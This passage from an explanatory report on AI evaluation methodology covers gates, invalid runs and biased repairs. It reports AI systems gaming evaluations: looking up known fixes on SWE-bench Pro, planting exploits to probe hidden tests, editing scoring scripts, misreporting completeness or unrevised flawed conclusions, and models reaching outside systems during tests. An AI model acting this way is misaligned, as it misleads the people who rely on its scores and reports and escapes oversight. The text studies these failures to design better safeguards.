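In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor had an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. The agent didn't know which runs had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most often, the model found the fix on the public web. In other runs, it searched the project's version history, which still contained later changes in Cursor's copy of the benchmark.

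Cursor then sealed the environment by removing the version history and blocking the internet, except for sites that supply software packages.

| Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The transcripts show how often Opus looked up the answer, and the sealed run gives a better idea of how much its score depended on doing so. If 63% of its successes used the known fix, it looked up the answer and passed on about 55% of all tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look up answers. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, it must have solved about three-quarters of the tasks it had passed after looking up the answer. Even if in the sealed run it had passed every task it failed the first time, that share would still be about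 half.

Sealing the environment also removes documentation and other legitimate help, so the 14 points do not measure cheating alone. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point, which suggests that this help matters little, although a newer model may use it more. Faulty tests could also make the sealed score too low. OpenAI found over-specific tests in SWE-bench Pro, which a model that copies the official fix will pass but a model that writes its own sound fix may fail.

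Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on a rival's score, and Jain also uses the result to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. However, Cursor reported a larger fall for its own model than for Opus, which counts in its favour. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that models tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping. Cursor's post gives no error rate for the auditing agent, so the 63% is less certain than the fall in the score, which does not depend on the auditor's judgment.

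Whether a lookup counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A programmer who finds an existing fix online has done the job well, and a benchmark of everyday software work might reasonably reward an agent for doing the same. The choice can greatly change the result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model could complete tasks 11.3 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success.

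## When a failed check should stop the experiment

An experiment may still be running when a check first fails, and finding the cause by swapping components and reading transcripts can take days, so the team has to decide whether to stop the run in the meantime. A *gate* is a check whose failure stops the run or blocks the use of its results. When a *diagnostic check* fails, the team records and reports the failure but carries on. Making every check a gate would let trivial faults halt good experiments, but with no gates a team could spend its whole budget on unusable scores.

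### Four questions

The choice between stopping and reporting depends on four questions:

1. Could the fault change the main claim?
2. Can the team put a limit on the size of its effect?
3. Can the team repair the results later from stored outputs?
4. Would continuing waste money, destroy evidence or risk harm?

If the fault can't change the main claim, the team should report the fault and carry on. For example, if the clock that records response times fails during a test of accuracy, the team can continue the test and leave the response times out of its report.

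A fault that could change the claim may still be tolerable if its effect has a known limit. In the earlier example where 32 of 400 outputs crashed the grader, the score had to lie between 64.5% and 72.5%, however those outputs should have been graded. That range supports a claim that the model passes more than half of the tasks, but not a claim that it beats a rival that scored 68%. The limit has to come from a count or a measurement, not from an impression that the fault is minor.

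Whether the team can repair the results later depends mostly on where the fault is. Aamir and Bin Adil separated generation from grading. Their transcripts took hours to compute, but regrading them after each correction took only a few minutes and about 1,000 judge calls per model. A failed judge check should therefore usually stop scoring but not generation.

A broken environment should stop both the runs and the grading. If a package is missing, the stored outputs show what the agent did without it, and regrading them can't show what the agent would have done with the package. If the team knows which tasks are affected, it can stop only those.

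Generation can continue while the judge is broken, with two exceptions. The first is when regrading requires data the team hasn't stored. For example, if the grader inspects a database that the harness deletes after each run, nobody can regrade the run later. The second is when scores influence later outputs. Gozel's experiment used the judge's scores to choose which programs would seed the next batch, so a faulty judge would have changed what the model wrote next. The same is true when a team trains a model on a judge's scores.

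The cost of continuing can justify a pause even when the evidence of a fault is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of a run will cost $4,000, that a fault would make it worthless, and that pausing to investigate costs $500. Pausing is then cheaper on average if the chance of a fault is above 12.5% (500/4,000). A failed control can easily raise the chance above that level, and in the earlier example of a pipeline that had run without trouble for months, it raised it to 42%. If the rest of the run cost only $600, the break-even point would be 83%, and the team would do better to let the run finish while somebody investigates.

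The need to preserve evidence can be a reason to stop or to continue. If the harness overwrites its logs, the team should stop the experiment at once. But if a provider will withdraw a model tomorrow, the team should keep collecting that model's outputs today, even if the judge is broken.

| What has failed | Generating outputs | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gets known cases wrong | continue and store everything | stop |
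| The judge gets known cases wrong, and its scores influence later outputs | stop | stop |
| The environment lacks a package the tasks need | stop the affected tasks | stop the affected tasks |
| The harness is not saving transcripts | stop | continue with complete records |
| The clock for response times has failed | continue | continue |

### Stopping for safety

An experiment sometimes has to stop to protect people and systems outside it, rather than to protect the validity of its conclusion. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and logs in to a stranger's server, the run has to stop even if the pipeline is recording everything correctly. Reuters reported that in 2026 Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models had reached outside systems during misconfigured tests.

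The two kinds of halt need different rules. Anyone on the team should be able to call a safety halt without proving that a score is wrong. The team should restart only after fixing the containment, even if the judge passes all its known cases. It should also keep the transcripts and report what the agent did.

### How often a gate is wrong

A gate can stop a sound experiment or let a faulty one through, and a team can calculate both risks before using it. Suppose a team will use a judge only if it gets at least 19 of 20 known cases right. If the judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of passing is:

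0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.36 + 0.38 = 0.74

The gate would therefore reject this good judge about a quarter of the time. A judge that is only 80% accurate would pass about 7% of the time.

| Gate | A 95%-accurate judge passes | An 80%-accurate judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 correct | 74% | 7% |
| 18 of 20 correct | 92% | 21% |
| 45 of 50 correct | 96% | 5% |

Lowering the requirement to 18 lets more good judges pass, but it also triples the number of poor judges that pass. Using 50 cases instead of 20 lowers both error rates. Labelling the extra 30 cases is a small burden compared with a halted experiment or a published mistake.

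These figures apply to a single attempt. If a team draws 20 fresh cases after each failure, an 80%-accurate judge has about a 51% chance of passing within ten attempts. The team should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and count every failure.

Adding more gates increases the number of false stops. With ten independent checks, each of which gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance that at least one stops a sound run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the overall rate near 5% would require each check to give a false alarm only about 0.5% of the time. Checks that read the same log often fail together, so the real figure may be lower than 40%, but such checks also add less protection than the same number of independent ones. It makes more sense to reserve gates for faults that could invalidate the main claim and to treat the other checks as diagnostic.

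A team can also combine several checks into one score. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to check automatically written benchmark tasks before any model attempts them. The checker looks at each task's structure, whether its environment can be rebuilt, whether its scoring is objective and how difficult it is. It gives each of these a status of PASS, FAIL, BLOCKED or WARN, which contributes to a weighted score out of 100. A task needs more than 80 points to enter the benchmark.

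The range of statuses is useful because it allows a warning to have a different effect from a failure. The weighted total is riskier, since good marks on minor points can offset a fault serious enough to invalidate the result. If rebuilding the environment carried 15 points (an invented weight), a task whose environment nobody could rebuild might still score 85 out of 100. A better rule would require a pass on every property the score needs to be meaningful, and use the total only for the rest.

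Rejected tasks are repaired and checked again, and accepted tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair. Each round adds another chance that a faulty task will pass the check. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by having people review every accepted task.

### Warnings and rejections in other fields

Medical laboratories have long distinguished warnings from rejections. Alongside patients' samples, a laboratory measures control samples whose usual mean and standard deviation (SD) it already knows. In 1981, the clinical chemist James Westgard and colleagues published a set of rules for interpreting the results, now known as the *Westgard rules*:

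| Control results | Response |
|---|---|
| One is more than 2 SD from the mean | Warning: apply the rules below |
| One is more than 3 SD from the mean | Reject the run |
| Two in a row are more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side | Reject the run |
| In one run, one is more than 2 SD above the mean and another more than 2 SD below | Reject the run |
| Four in a row are more than 1 SD from the mean on the same side | Reject the run |
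| Ten in a row are on the same side of the mean | Reject the run |

A control that is only slightly off produces a warning because such results are common. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of them fall more than 2 SD from the mean by chance. A laboratory that ran two controls each time and rejected the run if either was more than 2 SD off would reject about 9% of its sound runs. Rejecting only at 3 SD lowers that to about 0.5%. However, if a fault shifted every measurement by 2 SD, a single control would exceed the 3 SD limit only about 16% of the time.

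The rules about consecutive results recover some of that lost sensitivity. When there is no fault, a given set of ten consecutive results has about a 1 in 500 chance of falling entirely on one side of the mean. If a fault has shifted the measurements by 1 SD, that chance rises to about 18%.

A team that regularly has its judge rescore a fixed set of labelled items, as Li proposes, could use similar rules. It would look more closely after one day of slightly poor results and stop scoring after ten such days in a row.

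Companies that run online experiments use a different kind of gate. To compare two versions of a web page, they assign visitors at random, usually half to each version. A *sample-ratio check* then tests whether the recorded numbers match the planned split. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a million visitors who should have been split evenly divide into 502,000 and 498,000. This small imbalance is four standard errors from an even split, and chance would produce one at least that large in only about six of every 100,000 experiments.

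Such a mismatch usually makes the whole comparison suspect because the missing visitors may differ from the others. For example, if one version loads slowly, impatient visitors may leave before the software counts them. The remaining visitors are more patient, so that version could appear to keep people on the page longer even though it drives some visitors away.

An AI evaluation can compare the number of scored runs for each model without any labels or known answers. If two models each attempt 400 tasks and the pipeline returns 396 scores for one and 372 for the other, the difference is more than four standard errors. In the flight-booking test that Liu examined, the grader ran on 51% of one agent's conversations and 98% of another's, so this check would have failed immediately.

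Unlike a web company, an evaluation team usually knows which runs are missing, so it can also calculate the most they could change the result. In the example, 28 missing scores out of 400 could move the model's pass rate by at most 7 points. The team can report the mismatch and continue if the models are 30 points apart, but if they are 5 points apart, it should postpone the comparison until it knows why the scores are missing.

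### Two gates that were out of reach

A gate can also have a threshold that no available instrument could meet. Zhu and Zhang (2026) describe such a case in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to know whether a language model can predict from the first part of a written solution whether the final answer will be right. They *preregistered* the project's gates, meaning they fixed the thresholds in writing before collecting the data. The project failed two of these gates and ended before they could study that question.

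GPT-4o-mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A judge model, Qwen3.7-Plus, saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution's steps and gave a probability that the answer would be correct. In an early version, the judge answered with the label A or B, and swapping the meanings of the labels tended to reverse its ranking of the four solutions. Zhu and Zhang then asked every question both ways and averaged the results, which cancelled most of this bias.

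One of the two gates tested whether the corrected judge would rank the four solutions in the same order when asked again in the same session. Zhu and Zhang measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They required a median of at least 0.90 and got 0.400. Of the 31 usable comparisons, 29 fell below the threshold.

The other gate used a redesigned judge that ranked ten solutions at once. After at least 24 hours, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests without changing a byte. They required at least 99 of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 did.

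A team that checked only the execution records would have found nothing wrong with either run. Every request got a reply, with no retries or transport errors, and the software could read the format of every reply. The model name and the other recorded details of the service never changed.

#### Why the judge failed them

In the test with four solutions, the judge's probabilities typically moved by only 0.0067 when Zhu and Zhang repeated a reading. But in a typical group, the smallest gap between two neighbouring probabilities was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 20 million times smaller than that noise floor, so the order of solutions this close together was nearly random.

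The tasks had caused this. GPT-4o-mini got 78% of its solutions right, and only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions, so the other problems had no difference in correctness to rank. More sampling would not have helped much. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that averaged 500 answers per reading and needed 748,000 calls, and it failed the gate in all 500 simulations.

The researchers first attributed the failed replay to overnight drift in the provider's service. To test this, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting overnight made no measurable difference. A second round over five more days gave nearly the same result.

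Changing providers did not solve the problem. With four models from four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%. One provider returned the same software build identifier each time, but rankings still matched only 88% of the time.

Zhu and Zhang also tested an open model on a self-hosted server, using software designed to give the same output regardless of how many requests arrive at once. Among well-formed replies, rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. Heavy traffic can therefore cause instability of this size, but Zhu and Zhang do not claim it explains what happened at the commercial providers.

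If the judge's true agreement rate is 80% and each replay is independent, its chance of matching at least 99 of 100 rankings is less than one in 100 million. A judge with a true rate of 95% would pass only about 4% of the time. Failing this check is therefore weak evidence that a judge is worse than the alternatives, because nearly all judges, sound or faulty, would fail it. The measured agreement rate of 78% is much more informative than the fact that the judge failed.

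The gate may also have been stricter than the research required. In a later test, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge one correct solution and nine with planted errors. Their figures imply that it ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in about 88% of 3,060 comparisons. So a judge can be fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones even if it cannot repeat a full ranking of ten. However, the judge's accuracy depended more on the type of error than on the error's size, and it did worse than chance on large errors of one type.

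#### The metrics they refused to switch to

The same 100 replays look much better on other measures. The judge put the same solution first in 95 of them, and 98.6% of the 4,500 pairs of solutions stayed in the same order. Exact match is stricter because a ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and one swapped pair is enough to break the match. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring solutions.

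Zhu and Zhang chose their measure before seeing the data, and they reported a failure. If they had chosen it afterwards, they could have called the judge nearly stable. They also kept the original threshold, counted all 22 changed rankings and did not use their fallback method.

That was the right decision even though the gate was badly set. When the replay failed, the team had not yet shown that the threshold could not be met, and a gate that can be relaxed after any failure cannot stop an experiment. The proper remedy is to set a better gate and test it on new data.

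Aamir and Bin Adil's gate was easier to interpret. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that would predict whether the model was about to give up a right answer. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Their preregistered gate required at least 0.70, and the results for the two models were 0.582 and 0.548, so they did not run the next experiment, which would have removed the direction to see whether the behaviour changed.

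The same procedure scored 1.000 on a positive control, which was to detect whether a user had objected at all. The software could therefore reach 0.70, though only for a signal far easier to detect.

#### Pilot, simulate, freeze

Zhu and Zhang now recommend that a team take three steps before relying on a gate. The team first runs a small pilot to measure the judge's noise and the size of the differences the judge has to detect. It then simulates how often a sound judge and a degraded one would pass. Finally, it fixes the threshold only if the sound judge passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. If the 95%-accurate judge counts as sound and the 80%-accurate one as degraded, a gate of 19 out of 20 fails this standard and a gate of 45 out of 50 meets it.

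The pilot would have been cheap. The two campaigns used 52,988 request attempts, but a later test of about 1,000 calls, costing around three yuan, showed that the replay gate was unreachable.

A team that needs a complete ranking can combine several calls into one measurement. In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, two independent rankings were identical 94% of the time when each combined three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. The team has to fix the number of calls and the method of combining them in advance, because otherwise it could keep making calls until the rankings agree.

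#### Refusing what the software does not recognise

One of the follow-up experiments failed because of a fault in its timing check. The plan required at least two hours between rounds, and a program was meant to enforce this by reading each request's identifier. The new experiment's identifiers had a format the program did not recognise, so it allowed a round to start after 10.6 minutes. Zhu and Zhang abandoned that attempt after 618 requests and rewrote the program to reject any identifier it cannot read.

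Engineers say such a guard *fails closed*. By the same principle, an evaluation would count a judge's unreadable verdict as an error instead of a pass or a fail. The principle also applies to missing files, since a check that finds no data to examine has not passed.

When a check cannot run, a team can safely use a fallback instead of stopping the experiment. In STAGE-Claw, a language model may grade a task if the usual grading program crashes, times out or cannot read part of the final state. The language model makes different errors from the program, so the report should show which scores came from the fallback, and the team should calibrate the fallback separately.

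#### How far one preprint goes

Zhu and Zhang's study is a single preprint, but one good example is enough to support some of its conclusions. It shows that identical requests can return different rankings even when every recorded detail is the same, and that careful researchers can preregister a gate that their experiment has almost no chance of passing. The repeated replays and the tests with four providers make a one-day fault an unlikely explanation for the different rankings.

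The study cannshow how common such gates are or how noisy judges are in general. Nearly all its evidence comes from rankings of arithmetic solutions, and the study acknowledges that its task design created the near-ties. A judge that marks clearly different answers as pass or fail may be much more stable. The 80% agreement rate is therefore a reason for other teams to measure their own judges rather than reuse the figure.

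### When an AI agent runs the experiment

AI agents now run some experiments from start to finish, so it matters what they do when a check fails. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks based on published papers. In each of the 800 runs, the agent proposed a hypothesis, carried out the work, wrote a report and reviewed it. An automated judge then searched the report, code, logs and data for 45 types of failure.

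In the most common failure, which occurred in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion without revising it. In one run, an agent compared simple models with a neural network for forecasting the heating and cooling needs of buildings, and reported as its main finding that a simple model had beaten the network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of the variation it explained, was 0.076, and the agent had noted that values above 0.6 are typical.

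The neural network was in effect a positive control that had failed. The agent called its own headline result "uninterpretable" in the review for this reason. It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline but did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4%.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than the example. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed well with the experts overall (kappa = 0.75), but Fei and colleagues do not report its accuracy for each type of failure. They also have less confidence in the group of failures that includes this one. The figure does not separate agents that disclosed the flaw prominently from those that buried it, though disclosure is sometimes the right response. There is also no matching figure for human researchers.

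*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes two similar cases in long research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a required target and had done worse on all three materials used to test transfer. It wrote the paper anyway and checked only that the experimental records were complete. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that every planned experiment had run, but it took the list of experiments from the software that launched them, not from the original plan. Four planned experiments were missing from that list, so the program missed them and reported that everything was complete.

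Agents can also leave out the checks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists omitting critical control conditions among agents' errors. And an evaluation written by an AI assistant may run without measuring anything.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) counted an AI-written evaluation as successful only if it ran the first time and gave a meaningful result. Evaluations were rejected if they always gave the same score, used made-up data, or treated the tested agent's own answers as the correct ones. Specialised instructions and code templates raised the success rate from 17.5% to 65%. About a third of first attempts still failed, and checking only whether the code ran would have missed some of these failures.

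#### Putting the gate outside the agent

An agent told to stop when a check fails may not remember that instruction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents in two long projects lost track of instructions when their software compressed the conversation to save space. A gate in the surrounding software does not depend on the agent's memory. It could, for instance, reject any report until the known cases pass.

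*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents helped to design the experiments, write the code and draft the analyses, but their work could enter the results only after passing fixed checks. Every analysis script had to handle positive and negative controls correctly before it could run on the real data. A program also compared each reported number with the logged files. The checks caught two errors: a statistic that included decisions it should have left out, and a manuscript draft that an agent had shortened without saying so. This is the researchers' own account, and it can't show how many errors the checks missed.

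Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, offer some evidence that outside control helps. They asked agents to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks. In a pilot, the agents worked with the original code and data and reported their own scores. The agents gamed the evaluation on five of the 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set. Some declared the official metric incorrect or edited the scoring script.

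Zhong and colleagues then hid the test data from the working agent. A separate agent computed the scores, and another audited the runs for misconduct. The auditors flagged none of the later runs, although auditors from three model families flagged every known case of cheating from the pilot.

The improvement is encouraging, but its cause is unclear because the researchers had also repaired the benchmarks and their data splits and used a larger set of tasks. Removing the opportunity to cheat may have mattered more than the auditing. The auditors could also have missed kinds of cheating that did not appear in the pilot.

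An agent that says a metric is wrong may occasionally be right, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified show. Its objection deserves a reply, but the agent should not have permission to change the threshold, the known cases or the scoring code of a gate that checks its work. A person who does not depend on the result should decide whether to override the gate, preferably before seeing how the decision would change the score. The same rule makes sense for human researchers, who also have reasons to want a check to pass.

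Researchers who override a failed check should keep the failure on record. Panossian's study, described earlier, reports both the software's INVALID result and the argument for accepting the data, so readers can reject the argument if they find it weak.

Fei and colleagues did not test whether outside enforcement would make agents correct the flaws they find. An experiment could test this directly by planting a failing control partway through a research task. Half of the agents would see the failure in a log, and the other half could not submit a report until they had dealt with it. Some runs should contain a false alarm instead, because an agent that abandons its work at every warning would handle every planted fault correctly but be of little use.

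## Handling and reporting the results a failed check affects

A team has to decide what to do with the results a fault has affected, whether it stops the run or lets it finish. This decision can change the score by several points, so readers need to know which option the team chose and the scores the other options would have produced.

In an invented example, a team runs a model on 1,000 tasks. Of these runs, 560 pass, 380 fail, and 60 are invalid because a disk filled up and the tasks' data files would not load.

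| Treatment of the 60 invalid runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 560/940 | 59.6% |
| Count them as fails | 560/1,000 | 56.0% |
| Count them as passes | 620/1,000 | 62.0% |

If the other 940 scores are right, the pass rate with a working disk would have been somewhere between 56.0% and 62.0%. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. They require no assumption about the missing results. A single figure does require one, as this formula shows:

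score = 56.0% + r × 6.0 points

Here r is the share of the invalid runs that would have passed. Counting these runs as fails sets r to 0, while dropping them sets r to 59.6%, the pass rate of the valid runs.

The bounds don't account for chance variation. Adding the usual 95% margin of about 3 points at each end widens the range to 53–65%.

### Choosing a treatment

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
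|---|---|---|
| Repair and rerun everything | The fault may also have changed runs that look valid | It costs the most, and an old model may no longer be available |
| Rerun only the invalid runs | The fault hit runs that the team can identify, and no others | Runs that really failed get a second chance |
| Regrade the stored outputs | The fault was in extraction or grading | The outputs themselves may be spoiled |
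| Exclude the runs | The fault had nothing to do with the model or the difficulty of the task | The remaining tasks are easier or harder than the full set |
| Count them as fails | The benchmark claims to test reliability as well as skill | The model takes the blame for somebody else's fault |
| Give bounds | Nobody can rerun or regrade the runs | The range may be too wide to be useful |

In the example, the team can free disk space and rerun the 60 tasks once each. Suppose 21 pass and 39 fail. The score is then 581 out of 1,000, or 58.1%. Only 35% of the reruns passed, perhaps because tasks with large data files are harder, so dropping the 60 tasks would have overstated the score by 1.5 points.

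Epoch AI has used most of these options on a single benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, with 48 private problems in the first version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that it found faults in two of these problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other was in the problem statement, and regrading could not help because the models had answered the wrong question.

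Epoch AI therefore corrected the statement and reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The cutoff saved money, and weaker models would probably have failed anyway. But only the stronger models could gain the 2 points the problem is worth.

When a request to Gemini 3 Pro failed because of a provider error, Epoch AI retried it at least ten times and marked the answer as incorrect if it still failed. With Grok 4, Epoch AI was short of time, so it sent failed runs straight to scoring, which usually marked them as incorrect. Readers can calculate the bounds from the published scores and error counts.

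| Model | Published Tier 4 score | Runs with errors | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% (9 of 48) | 3 | 18.8% to 25.0% |
| Grok 4 | 2% (1 of 48) | 8 | 2.1% to 18.8% |

Grok 4's upper bound is nine times its published score. To reach it, the model would have had to solve all eight problems that had errors despite solving only one of the other 40, which is hard to believe. The bounds rule out only what the data alone can exclude, so a team may reasonably argue for a narrower range if it gives its reasons.

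A random sample can be better than a full set with many gaps. The provider that Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3.2 had a very high error rate, so Epoch AI drew 100 problems at random from the 290 private ones in the easier tiers and retried each until it got a complete run. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large, but leaves no missing results to make assumptions about. But retrying until a run completes can also introduce bias. If long answers are more likely to time out, the completed runs will be the ones in which the model happened to answer briefly.

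Small gaps may not be worth repairing. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has accepted a FrontierMath run if no more than 2% of its samples fail. Those samples could change the result by at most 2 percentage points.

Missing results matter more when scores come from different evaluators. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If both models skipped the same problems, their scores can be compared with each other. But a model that passed 70% of the 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, so a rival that scored 69% on the full set might be ahead or behind.

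### When dropping runs favours one model

Dropping invalid runs is harmless if they are a random sample of all runs, but it can badly distort a comparison if one model's way of working causes more crashes than another's.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. With enough memory, models A and B would each pass 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Model A writes compact programs and never crashes. Model B installs large software packages, and 200 of its attempts at hard tasks run out of memory.

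| Treatment of model B's crashes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop model B's 200 runs | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| Count them as fails | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Give bounds | 60.0% | 54.0% to 74.0% |
| Drop the same 200 tasks for both models | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Weight easy and hard tasks equally | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Dropping the crashes puts model B 7.5 points ahead because most of its remaining tasks are easy. Counting the crashes as failures puts it 6 points behind. Dropping the same tasks for both models makes the comparison fair, but both scores are then for an easier benchmark. In the last row, the team averages model B's pass rates on the easy and hard tasks that ran, which recovers the right answer.

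The last two treatments work only if model B's crashes on hard tasks are unrelated to whether it would have passed them. If the agent mostly crashes when it is already going to fail, as Anthropic suspected of the crashes at its tightest memory limit, both treatments would still overstate model B's performance. The team can test this by rerunning some of the crashed tasks with more memory. If the benchmark is presented as a test of what a model can do within a stated memory limit, the crashes are valid fails.

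### METR's three time horizons

If 6% of runs are invalid, they can move a pass rate by at most 6 points. Other statistics are much more sensitive. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

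METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
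| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that best show where the model starts to fail. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

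The 11.3-hour figure has the narrowest interval and follows the rule METR normally uses. But it depends on how much cheating METR detected, since any it missed would count as success. It may also understate the model's skill, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

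Under all three treatments, the interval doesn't extend below 5 hours, so the model can probably complete tasks of a few hours, unless METR missed a lot of cheating. The results don't show whether it beats a rival with a horizon of 20 hours.

METR concludes that the model's software and research skills are not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A new run with the shortcuts closed, like Cursor's on SWE-bench Pro, would give better evidence than any way of rescoring the old attempts.

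### Checking only the unwelcome results

A team can bias a score even if every repair it makes is correct. Suppose 580 of 1,000 outputs are good. The grader wrongly fails 30 good outputs and wrongly passes 30 bad ones, so the errors cancel out and the reported score is correct at 58.0%. The team had hoped for a higher score, so an engineer rereads all the fails and corrects the 30 mistakes, which raises the score to 61.0%. The new score is 3 points too high because nobody reread the passes, which still include the 30 bad outputs.

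The same thing happens if a developer investigates its own model's failures but not a rival's, or if a team keeps looking for bugs until the score reaches the figure it expected. Selective checking can also lower a score, if a developer that wants its model to look safe rechecks only the successful attacks.

Physicists know the problem well. In a 1974 address, Richard Feynman described what happened after Robert Millikan published a slightly low value for the charge of the electron. By Feynman's account, later researchers who got a much higher value looked for a reason to distrust it, while those who got a value close to Millikan's checked less carefully. The published values rose gradually to the correct one when they could have reached it at once.

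Announcing only the good results has a similar effect. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports that AI has solved open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom instead chose 68 open problems in advance, gave each of five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem, and reported all the results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

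### Keeping repairs even-handed

The simplest remedy is to audit passes and fails in the same way. If the team in the example can read 200 outputs, it could draw 100 at random from the 580 passes and 100 from the 420 fails. It would expect to find about five wrong passes and seven wrong fails. Those rates imply about 29 errors of each kind across all 1,000 outputs, so the net correction to the pass rate is close to zero. The 95% margin on that correction would be about 3 points either way, so an audit of this size could not justify a correction of 1 or 2 points.

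Setting the rules beforehand removes many of the decisions that the team's hopes for the result could influence. The rules should state which errors make a run invalid, how many times the team will retry it, and what happens if the last retry fails. For example, a run could count as invalid only if the log shows a disk or network error before the agent's first command. A vaguer rule could bias the score by letting the team mistake genuine fails for invalid runs. If the team reran 50 such fails and the model passed 40% of them on the second attempt, the score would rise by 2 points.

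No set of rules covers every fault, so someone will have to make decisions during the experiment. In a *blinded repair*, that person does not know how the decision will affect the score. A colleague hides the models' names and the grader's verdicts, as in the blinded transcript reviews described earlier, and reveals them only after the reviewer has marked every run as valid or invalid. Programmers can also repair the scoring code with the models' names replaced by random letters.

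Blinding is rarely perfect. A reviewer may recognise a model by its style, and a transcript often makes it obvious whether the agent succeeded. Even imperfect blinding stops the reviewer from seeing the score move towards a target.

*Registered Reports* go further by taking the results out of the decision to publish. In this format, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers assess a study's question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and the data pass quality checks.

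Those checks have to be *outcome-neutral*, meaning that whether the data pass them can't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a new prompt makes a model better at coding. Suitable checks might require the reference solutions to pass, an empty submission to fail, and no more than 2% of runs to be invalid under either prompt. Requiring the new prompt to score at least as well as the old one would not be neutral, because it would discard the experiments that count against the hypothesis.

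An AI team can use the same idea without a journal by publishing its checks, with a date, before it starts the run. It then has to keep to them even if the result is bad, as Zhu and Zhang did when they reported both of their failed gates and disclosed every block of data they had excluded.

### When a fixed rule preserves a known error

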